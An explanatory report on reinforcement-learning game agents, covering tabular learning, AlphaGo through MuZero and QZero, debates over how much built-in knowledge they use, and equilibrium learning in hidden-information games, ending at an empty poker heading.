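# Superhuman reinforcement-learning game agents and what their play shows about narrow and general capability

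## Games, reinforcement learning and the agents in question

A reinforcement-learning game agent is a program that learns to play a game by trial and error. It receives the result of its play as a number and adjusts itself to make the moves that led to good results more likely. Since 2016, agents of this kind have beaten the best human players of Go, Dota 2 and Stratego, as well as the strongest conventional programs for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Several learned without using any human games.

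Machines had beaten champions before, mostly by other methods. The chess computer Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored each one with a formula. Chess experts chose what the formula considered, though Plaat (2026) notes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, that the engineers used a database of master games to tune the formula's weights. The later agents learn for themselves how to judge a position.

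### Learning noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show all the parts of a reinforcement-learning problem. The board position is the *state*, a move is an *action*, and the result is the *reward*, for example 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The agent plays crosses and knows the rules but no tactics.

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose moves. In every position, the policy assigns each legal move a probability. On an empty tic-tac-toe board, an untrained policy gives each of the nine squares a probability of 1/9. Training shifts most of the probability to a few good moves.

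Its *value function* is an estimate of how well a position will turn out. Only 5,478 positions can arise in noughts and crosses, so here the value function can be a plain table with one number for each. Finished games go into the table with their true scores, and every other position starts at 0.5, which is no more than a blank guess. The agent then plays, usually choosing the move that leads to the position with the highest number, and after each of its moves it corrects the number for the position it has just left behind:

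V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the position after the agent's previous move, s′ is the position after its latest one, and α is a small step size, for example 0.1. Suppose the agent completes a row and wins. The winning position has value 1, so the value of the position before it rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. If a later game passes through that 0.55 position, the value of the position before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505. The win therefore raises the values of earlier positions, one move further back per visit, and after enough games the values in the table distinguish promising positions from bad ones.

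An agent that always picked the move with the highest estimated value would never find out which moves it had underrated early on, so the agents sometimes play a random move. Every method of this kind has to strike some balance between experimenting and relying on what already works.

The formula does not yet specify who plays noughts. If the opponent is a person who never blocks diagonals, the agent will learn to win on diagonals and very little else, because its numbers are based on results against that person. In *self-play*, the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the agent. This provides an endless supply of games without human players, and the opponent improves as the agent does. In noughts and crosses, the two copies should end up drawing, because neither side can force a win.

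The last part is *search*, looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Suppose noughts has two in a row and the third square is empty. A half-trained table may give a high number to an attacking move elsewhere. A search that checks the opponent's replies to each candidate move will find the reply that wins for noughts and choose the block. In a game this small, search could replace learning entirely, because a computer can run through all 255,168 possible games.

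Serious games have too many positions for a full table or a full search. Agents therefore replace the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which takes in a position and outputs a value, a policy or both. Because the network responds similarly to similar positions, it can give usable estimates for positions that were not in its training data. The search stops after some moves and uses the network's value instead of continuing to the end of the game, and the policy narrows down which moves to follow. This can greatly reduce the number of positions examined. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, an agent for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined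 70 million.

### The games, and what makes them hard

Four games come up again and again in this field, apart from chess.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it. Each player aims to control more territory than the other.

Stratego is a two-player board game similar to chess, but each player's piece types start out hidden from the opponent. Each player arranges 40 pieces, including a Flag, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their piece's type, and at least one of the two pieces leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

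Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, a "hero" with its own abilities, and earns gold to make it stronger. Each team sees only part of the map. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base.

StarCraft II is a video game of economic planning and war, usually for one player against another. Both players gather resources, construct buildings, develop technology and train armies at the same time, while seeing only part of the map. A player wins by destroying the opponent's buildings or making the opponent give up.

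Researchers usually start measuring a game's difficulty by counting its possible positions. Plaat collects estimates of 10¹⁸ for checkers, 10²⁰ for backgammon, 10⁴⁷ for chess, 10⁷¹ for shogi, 10¹⁷⁰ for Go and, conservatively, 10¹⁶⁸⁵ for StarCraft. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* gives 10⁵³⁵ for Stratego. Checkers is just small enough that researchers proved in 2007, with a very long computation, that perfect play leads to a draw. Nobody can do the same for the larger games by going through their positions.

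These counts are a poor measure of how hard a game is to play well. Shogi has some 10²⁴ times as many positions as chess, yet programs built like chess programs later beat its champions too. In both games, a program can estimate roughly who is ahead using simple rules of thumb, such as counting the pieces on each side. Go has no such rules, because a stone may matter only a hundred moves later, in a part of the board where nothing has happened yet. Go programs built like chess programs remained at amateur level for years. A learned value function was useful in Go because nobody knew how to write a good one by hand.

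Longer games make it harder to tell which moves decided the result. A game of noughts and crosses ends after nine moves at most, so it is fairly easy to tell which move lost it. Stratego games often run to hundreds of moves, and a Dota 2 match takes most of an hour, with decisions every second. If the only reward is the final result, the agent must divide the credit or blame among all its actions.

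In chess or Go, the best move is the one that leads to the position with the highest value. In Stratego, where information is hidden, the value of a move also depends on what the opponent believes, which depends in turn on what the player would have done with other pieces. Advancing a weak piece is a convincing bluff only if the player sometimes advances strong ones in the same way. Zewe (2026) explains in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, an article on the agent Ataraxos, that the more often a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it and the less effective each bluff becomes. Good play therefore has to be partly random, and the ideal mixture is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

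The amount of hidden information also matters. In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, few enough for a program to track them all. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Ataraxos, puts the number of possible piece configurations in Stratego at over 10³³. The methods that had worked in poker need more computation as this number grows, and they are infeasible at Stratego's scale.

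Video games add further difficulties. A chess program can spend a minute on a move, but StarCraft runs in real time, so an agent's army may stand idle while the agent chooses an action. There are also far more actions to choose from. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves and a Go position about 250, while estimates for StarCraft range from 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ possible actions at a given moment. In a team game such as Dota 2, the five players on a team share one result. A player can do everything right and still lose, or blunder and win, so the reward is a noisy signal about any one player's choices.

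### The landmark agents

The table lists the agents that matter most for the rest of this report. "Human games" means records of people playing, which the agent learned to imitate at some stage of training. "Search" means that the agent explicitly looks ahead during play.

| Year | Agent | Game | Human games used? | Search used? | Strongest opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | TD-Gammon | Backgammon | No | Yes, a few moves deep | Neil Kazaros, a world-class player (beaten by a later version) |
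| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Yes | Yes | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles |
| 2017 | Libratus | Two-player poker | No | Yes | Leading professionals |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Go | Yes | Yes | Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | No | Yes | Earlier versions of AlphaGo |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | No | Yes | The programs Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaGo Zero (a version with three days of training) |
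| 2018 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Yes | No | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a leading professional |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | No | No | OG, the reigning world champion team |
| 2019 | Pluribus | Six-player poker | No | Yes | Leading professionals |
| 2022 | DeepNash | Stratego | No | No | Expert players on the online platform Gravon |
| 2025 (in *Nature*, 2026) | Ataraxos | Stratego | No | Yes | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion |

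AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, is a mixed case. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the agent learned from both expert games and self-play, so its victory alone could not show how much it owed to people. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without expert games. TD-Gammon has a "no" in that column because it trained by playing itself, but its later versions still used human knowledge. Its developer, Gerald Tesauro of IBM, gave them hand-made descriptions of features that backgammon experts consider important.

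The poker agents Libratus and Pluribus are borderline cases of reinforcement learning. They learned through counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and shifts probability towards the actions that would have scored better. Some specialists would call this a close relative of reinforcement learning rather than a form of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, counts Libratus among the successes of reinforcement learning. The distinction hardly matters when comparing agents with people.

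Of the two Stratego agents in the table, DeepNash played without search and fell short of the very best players, while Ataraxos used search and beat one of the greatest. The agents also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from search.

Reinforcement learning has also produced agents for simulated car racing and for table tennis, where physical control matters more than strategy.

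### What does success at a game show?

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod compared chess in AI research to the fruit fly in genetics. Biologists breed fruit flies because they reproduce quickly and because much of what holds for a fly holds for other organisms. Games have similar attractions for AI researchers because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of rounds, and the score is beyond dispute. The comparison also assumes that what researchers learn from a game will hold outside it.

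In people, skill at a hard game seems a fairly safe sign of wider ability. A world-level chess player can also cook, argue, read a contract and learn a new board game in an evening. Plaat suggests that this is why victories such as AlphaGo's make such an impression: when a machine does something that demands great intelligence from a human, people readily assume that it would do well at other things too, as a human would.

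AlphaZero shows that a general training method can produce narrow agents. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go, which is strong evidence that the method is general. But they trained a separate instance for each game. The instance that beat Stockfish at chess had learned nothing about shogi or about tasks outside games, such as reading a contract. Ataraxos is likewise a family of separately trained agents, which Sokota and colleagues produced by applying their techniques to four games.

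An agent can be the best player in the world at one game and unable to do anything else. Its success could be evidence about intelligence, about the method that produced the agent, or mainly about the game.

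## How an agent learns a board game from self-play alone

Between 2016 and 2020, DeepMind published four game-playing programs, each of which built in less human knowledge than the one before. AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without them, AlphaZero also dropped techniques that suit only Go, and MuZero did not need the rules to look ahead.

### AlphaGo's start from human games

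Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006. To judge a position, it played semi-random moves to the end of the game many times and counted the wins. It sampled some continuations and deliberately skipped others. Plaat recalls how much this upset researchers brought up on chess programs, which tried to check every reply because a harmless-looking move can hide a deep attack. The method took Go programs to a strong amateur level, where they stayed for years. Experts thought a program of grandmaster strength was at least ten years away.

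AlphaGo combined this search with two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the value function. The policy network first learned to imitate people from 30 million positions in expert games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned to predict who would win those self-play games. During a match, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with rollouts, an older method of quick playouts, to judge the positions its search reached. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016.

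AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. DeepMind (2017) said in its announcement that it wanted to avoid relying on human expertise because, for some problems, that expertise is expensive, unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues add in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that imitating experts may limit an agent's strength. AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor AlphaGo's hand-made descriptions of the board. Its only inputs were the current positions of the stones, their positions over the previous seven turns, and whose turn it was. It also dropped the rollouts and used a single network to produce both the policy and the value.

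### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense. Training then repeats five steps.

1. **Network output.** The network takes in a position, s, and returns two things. One is p, a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 intersections and a pass). The other is v, an estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
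2. **Tree search.** The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move along the line.
3. **Visit counts.** The program counts how many simulations went through each available move. Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new policy, π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program draws its move at random from π, so that the games vary. After that it plays the most visited move.
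4. **Game result.** The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game then gets a label, z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. **Update.** Each position has now become a training example made up of s, π and z. The program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z, and the next games begin.

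AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network, which took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current one.

The update works by reducing a number called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the value estimate was from the result. If v was 0.4 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, and if the player lost, it is 1.96. The second term is a sum over all moves a, and it is large when the network gave a low probability to a move that the search visited often. If the search put all its visits on one move, the term is 4.6 if the network gave that move a probability of 0.01, and 0.7 if the probability was 0.5. In the last term, θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and k is a small constant, 0.0001. This term keeps the numbers small, which helps stop the network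 memorising individual games.

### One step of the search

Each simulation has to choose a move at every position it passes through. It takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + cP√(total visits)/(1 + N)

Q is the average value, for the player choosing, of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability the network's policy gave the move. N is the number of times the move has been visited, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves available in the position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration relative to the averages. The second part of the formula is a bonus that is large for moves the policy favours and shrinks as a move's visit count rises.

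Suppose c is 1.5 and the position has had 100 visits, so that the square root is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 71 ≈ 0.13 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.50 | 1.5 × 0.30 × 10 / 30 = 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.5 × 0.01 × 10 / 2 ≈ 0.08 | 0.78 |

The next simulation goes to C, although the policy gave it the lowest probability of the three. C's high average comes from a single evaluation, which may have been a fluke. If the second evaluation comes out at 0.10, C's average drops to 0.40 and its score to 0.45, and the search goes back to A and B.

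If instead C keeps its average of 0.70, and the others keep theirs, C will have about 1,300 of the 1,600 visits by the end of the search, and the program will almost certainly play it. The training target for C will be above 0.8, although the network first gave it a probability of 0.01. Search can also lead the program to play a move the policy rated unlikely in actual matches, as it did with AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol.

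### Why the loop improves the policy, and when it can stall

The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, so the next search starts from a better first guess. Search adds a lot of strength even in a finished agent. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the network's top-ranked move.

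If the network learned only from its own search, its estimates and the search's could agree but be wrong. Training on game results as well prevents much of this, because the rules determine those results. Early in training, the network can learn most easily about positions near the end of a game, where the result is almost settled. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then use those estimates, so accurate estimates spread backwards through the game, much as they did in the table for noughts and crosses.

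None of this guarantees steady progress. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in the MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, note that this kind of search converges on the correct value of a position as the number of simulations approaches infinity. In practice, a search stops after 800 or 1,600 simulations.

An agent can stall because its search never tries the right move. Suppose the search in the example had not yet visited C. An untried move starts with a Q of 0, so C's score would be only 1.5 × 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.15. If A and B kept their averages, the search would not visit C until roughly the 1,350th simulation. With a P of 0.001, C would get no visits. Its training target would then be zero, and the network would learn to give C an even lower P.

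During training, AlphaGo Zero addressed this by replacing a quarter of P with random noise that falls mostly on a few moves. If the noise gives C a share of 0.2, its P rises to about 0.06 and its score at 100 visits to about 0.86, which is enough for the search to visit C immediately. But the program adds noise only in the position where it is about to move, so the search may still not examine a strong reply three moves later.

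The other danger is a mistake that both players share. If the network misjudges some kind of position, its opponent misjudges it too and may never exploit the error. KataGo, a later Go program that learned through a similar loop, had blind spots that human players could exploit.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some things surprisingly late. In a "ladder", one player chases a group of stones across the board through a long series of forced moves. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only well into training. This is perhaps because the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, many moves beyond where a short search stops.

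Earlier researchers had also worried that self-play would go in circles, with an agent learning to beat its latest version and forgetting how to beat older ones. Silver and colleagues found no sign of this in AlphaGo Zero, whose strength rose smoothly.

### What AlphaGo Zero gained without human games

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, and its opponent used 48.

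A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting agent won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm, but it began by imitating human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts, so the score does not isolate the effect of the human games.

Silver and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a network of the same design to imitate human moves. This network correctly predicted professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. Yet the self-taught agent was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The imitating network learned from amateur games on an online server, so imitating professionals might have produced a stronger player.

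In Go, an agent can far surpass the best humans without seeing any human games or starting from a human-like policy.

### AlphaZero gives up the Go-specific parts

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero could turn every training position into eight. This isn't true of chess, and AlphaZero dropped the step. It also dropped the test games between old and new networks and trained one network continuously. Its value function estimated the average result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. The only settings that still differed between games were the exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the updates.

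Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in about 9 hours and 24 million games of shogi in about 12 hours. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate these games, so the chess run took about 45,000 chip-hours, or five years on a single chip.

In the first match against Stockfish, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on critical positions. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed.

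*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) answered such doubts with a longer match. AlphaZero and Stockfish played 1,000 games, with three hours each per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also clearly beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves, and it still came out ahead when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The two programs ran on different kinds of chip, so nobody could give them exactly equal computing power, but AlphaZero's advantage did not depend on one odd choice of conditions.

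In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero without using the board's symmetries. The symmetries had made AlphaGo Zero's learning more efficient, but an agent with enough self-play could do without them. The same network design also worked for chess, though it suits chess less well. The network processes a local pattern the same way wherever it appears on the board. This fits Go, but in chess a pawn's options depend on its rank, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

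### MuZero learns a model of the game

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, published as a preprint in 2019 and in *Nature* in 2020, uses a learned model for all three instead.

MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the current board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. MuZero can therefore search through sequences of imagined moves without working out the board positions they would lead to.

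During training, the program starts from a position in a real game and uses its model to simulate the next five moves that the players made. It then adjusts the model so that, at each step, the predicted policy matches the visit counts and the predicted value matches the game's result. The hidden state needs to keep only the information about the board that helps with these predictions.

MuZero is still given the list of legal moves in the actual position, and it considers only those. Deeper in the search, it can consider illegal moves, but the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

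Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network. In Go, searching with MuZero's learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

The same algorithm learned 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator for looking ahead. Its median score, measured from the level of random play, was about 20 times that of human testers. But it scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player of that game must do many things right before scoring any points, and an agent that learns only from rewards has little to learn from if it never finds any.

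### Learning Go without search

All four programs used search, so their success did not show whether an agent could learn Go without looking ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, January 2026) presented QZero, which does not search during training.

QZero has one network, which gives every possible move a number, Q, for how well things should turn out after it. The policy follows directly from these numbers, with higher probabilities for moves with higher Q. After a move, training pushes its Q towards this target:

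r − Σ π(a′) [Q(a′) − α log π(a′)]

Here r is the reward, which is zero until the game ends. The sum runs over the opponent's possible replies a′, and π(a′) is the probability of each. The sum has a minus sign because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The term with α gives a small reward for spreading probability over several moves, so that the policy doesn't settle on one too early. The agent thus learns each estimate from the estimates one move later, as in noughts and crosses.

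This can go wrong at the start, when those later estimates are random. Liu and Wang tried three times to train QZero this way from the beginning, and each time the network ended up giving every move the same value. They then added a first phase, called ignition, in which the network learns the value of each move directly from the final result of the game. With ignition, all three attempts worked.

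QZero trained for five months on seven graphics cards and reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on an online Go platform. Liu and Wang call this comparable to AlphaGo, based on AlphaGo's network playing without search. They estimate QZero's Elo rating at 2,000 to 2,100, against about 2,200 for AlphaGo's network and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's. Top professionals are rated around 3,600 to 3,800, so QZero is far from superhuman, even though ratings from different groups of opponents are only roughly comparable.

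So an agent can learn to play Go well from scratch without search. It is still unclear whether superhuman play requires search, because QZero used a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's hardware and was still improving when its training run ended.

Other evidence suggests that search makes learning much more efficient. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with Q-learning, the family of methods QZero belongs to, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the version without search learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a post about KataGo from Jane Street, the trading firm where its developer worked, reports that training with search can reach amateur dan level in a day or two on a few graphics cards. This isn't a controlled comparison with QZero, because KataGo has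 many other improvements and the dan ranks cover a wide range of strength, but the difference from QZero's five months is large.

### What "purely by reinforcement learning" excludes

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, by "a pure reinforcement learning approach". A reasonable definition is that an agent learns a game purely by reinforcement learning if its network starts from random settings and it learns about good play only from the results of its own games. AlphaGo doesn't meet this definition because it began by imitating experts, and neither does the StarCraft agent AlphaStar, which learned from replays of human matches. AlphaGo Master doesn't meet it either, although most of its method was the same as AlphaGo Zero's.

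AlphaGo Zero passes, but people supplied a good deal besides human games.

| Supplied by people | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero | QZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hand-made features of positions | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules for use inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No search |
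| Legal moves and results in the actual game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network design suited to a grid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rules are the easiest item to accept, because they define what a player may do and who has won, and a human beginner gets them too. The symmetries follow from the rules, but a person had to notice them and write them into the program. The network learns from them that two positions are equally good, but not how good either one is.

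The network's design builds in a little more knowledge, because it assumes that nearby stones matter to each other and that patterns keep their meaning across the board. Search is the hardest part to reconcile with learning from self-play alone. It contains no knowledge of Go strategy, but it supplies the policy's training targets, and nobody expects the agent to discover it. "Reinforcement learning with built-in search" would describe the first four programs more exactly.

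Small design choices can also give an agent human knowledge of the game. Liu and Wang added a bonus for winning by more points to QZero's reward to encourage active play to the end, although a win in Go counts the same by any margin. MuZero's input includes the last 100 positions in chess, compared with 8 in Go, because a chess game can end in a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. MuZero had to learn the effects of this rule, but its designers knew the rule and included the information it needed.

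The psychologist Gary Marcus made the best-known case against describing these agents as blank slates in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats what a mind can do as a function of its innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost none of the first three. AlphaGo Zero had tree search, a network structure suited to Go, the rules, and a special procedure for symmetries, none of which it learned. Marcus points out that even leaving the symmetries out for chess was a decision people made using their knowledge of chess.

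Marcus also compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari agent, which had no game rules, no tree search and no game-specific representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried this simpler agent on Go and that it failed. If it could not have learned top-level Go, AlphaGo Zero's success would owe much to its extra structure and would show "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

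Silver and colleagues disclosed these ingredients in their paper, which lists the rules, the scoring, the grid and the symmetries as domain knowledge. They and Marcus disagree about what the ingredients prove. Silver and colleagues care most that the system received no human advice about good moves. Marcus asks how much any learner needs before experience can teach it anything, and the absence of human games does little to answer that question.

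Later programs used less of the built-in knowledge on Marcus's list. AlphaZero did not use the board's symmetries even for Go and still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero, so the symmetries were helpful but not necessary. Marcus wrote that these systems could not learn the rules of a game, but MuZero later learned the parts of the rules it needed for its search. Marcus also expected that an agent that could play both board games and Atari would need more innate machinery than an agent for either alone. MuZero played both with one algorithm and less knowledge of the rules, though its designers still adjusted the network and the number of simulations for Atari.

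Tree search looks more likely to be essential. QZero, a relative of the Atari agent, shows that such an agent can learn Go with some changes, but it has reached only amateur strength. This fits Marcus's claim that the best results depended on the added structure. Every one of these programs has used at least one of search, symmetries and a supplied set of rules.

Marcus also warns that removing built-in parts one by one can show how little a narrow class of tasks needs, but other tasks may need more. Go, chess and shogi all have two players, no element of chance, and a board that both sides can see in full. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

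## How agents learn games with hidden information

In games with hidden information, an agent cannot simply choose the move with the highest value, as it can in Go. A small poker example shows why, and what the agent can do instead.

### A bluffing example

In the last round of a simplified poker game, the pot holds 1 chip. Player A's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only A knows which. A can bet 1 chip or check, which means not betting. If A checks, both players show their hands and the better hand takes the pot. If A bets, player B can fold, which gives A the pot, or call, which means matching the bet. After a call, the players compare hands and the better hand wins all the chips.

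Player A should always bet with the winning hand, since a bet can only add to the winnings. Deciding how often to bluff with the losing hand is harder.

Suppose B folds to every bet. A bluff then wins 1 chip, while checking the losing hand wins nothing, so an agent that picks the highest-value move will bluff every time. Half of A's bets are then bluffs, and B does better by calling them all. Each bluff now loses 1 chip, so the agent stops bluffing, B goes back to folding, and the cycle repeats. The value of betting the winning hand also changes, from 1 chip when B folds to 2 when B calls, so it depends on what A would have done with the losing hand.

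A can escape this by bluffing just often enough that B gains nothing from either reply. If a fraction b of A's bets are bluffs, B's calls win 2 chips (the pot and A's bet) in that fraction of cases and lose 1 chip in the rest. On average, a call earns

2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

Folding earns 0, so B is indifferent between calling and folding when b = 1/3. A should therefore make one bet in three a bluff, which here means bluffing with half of the losing hands.

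B can make A indifferent in the same way. If B calls a fraction c of the time, a bluff wins 1 chip when B folds and loses 1 when B calls:

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

This equals the value of checking, 0, when c = 1/2. B should call half the time.

Against an opponent who always finds the best reply, A earns 0.75 chips per round with this mixture. Never bluffing and always bluffing both earn 0.5.

When A bluffs half the time, B earns the same by calling every time as by calling half the time. B still has a reason to call exactly half the time, because if B called more often, A could stop bluffing and collect extra chips with the winning hands. Even if A knows the exact value of every move, A can't work out from those values that it should bluff half the time, because bluffing and checking are both worth 0 at the right frequencies.

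### Nash equilibrium

The two strategies in the example form a Nash equilibrium, and each is a *mixed strategy*, one that chooses at random between actions with fixed probabilities. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, let V(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average result when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. The pair (π₁\*, π₂\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every other π₁ and π₂,

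V(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂)

The left half means that player 1 cannot gain by switching to another policy, and the right half means that the same is true for player 2. The right half also guarantees that player 1 will average at least V(π₁\*, π₂\*) whatever the opponent does. A player who follows an equilibrium and plays each side equally often will at least break even on average against any opponent. Chess and Go also have equilibria, but neither game requires a player to randomise, so AlphaZero could do without mixed strategies.

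An equilibrium strategy doesn't win the most against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper wins every round. The guarantee also disappears in games with three or more players, because two players' combined play may hurt the third.

### Why self-play goes in circles

Self-play can easily cycle through the same strategies in games that call for mixed strategies, though AlphaGo Zero's did not. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent playing against a copy of itself that favours rock learns to favour paper, then scissors, then rock again. The equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, but an agent that only learns to beat its current copy doesn't settle there.

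Learning gradually doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and the agent starts by playing rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. At every update, it multiplies the probability of each action by e^q, where q is that action's average result against the current copy of itself, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Paper peaks at 61% after four updates, scissors at 76% after nine, and rock at 87% after fourteen. The agent's strategy circles the equilibrium and moves further away from it as training continues.

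Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that a broad family of learning rules can cycle like this in games with hidden information. If the updates are infinitely small, the policy keeps returning close to where it started instead of spiralling outwards, but the average of all the policies along the way approaches an equilibrium. This average is useful if the policy is a table, but it is hard to average the behaviour of thousands of successive neural networks.

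*Regularisation* damps the cycle by penalising the agent for straying from a reference policy. One version is magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) studied in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. Its update is

new policy ∝ [old policy × ρ^(αη) × e^(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη))

Here ρ is the reference policy, or "magnet", α is the strength of its pull, and η is the step size. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. With α = 0, this is the rule that went in circles. With α and η both 1 and a magnet that gives all three actions equal probability, the agent takes the square root of each number before rescaling. From the same starting point, the first update gives 41% rock, 33% paper and 26% scissors. After five updates, every action is within one percentage point of a third.

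For a game with payoffs between −1 and 1, the convergence proof requires the step size η to be no larger than the strength of the pull, α, so an agent under a weak pull has to take small steps.

Rock-paper-scissors is an easy case because the magnet, the strategy that training pulls the agent toward, is exactly the equilibrium. In most games it isn't, and the agent settles somewhere between the magnet and the equilibrium. DeepNash handles this bias by repeatedly moving the magnet, and Ataraxos by gradually weakening it.

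### The poker agents

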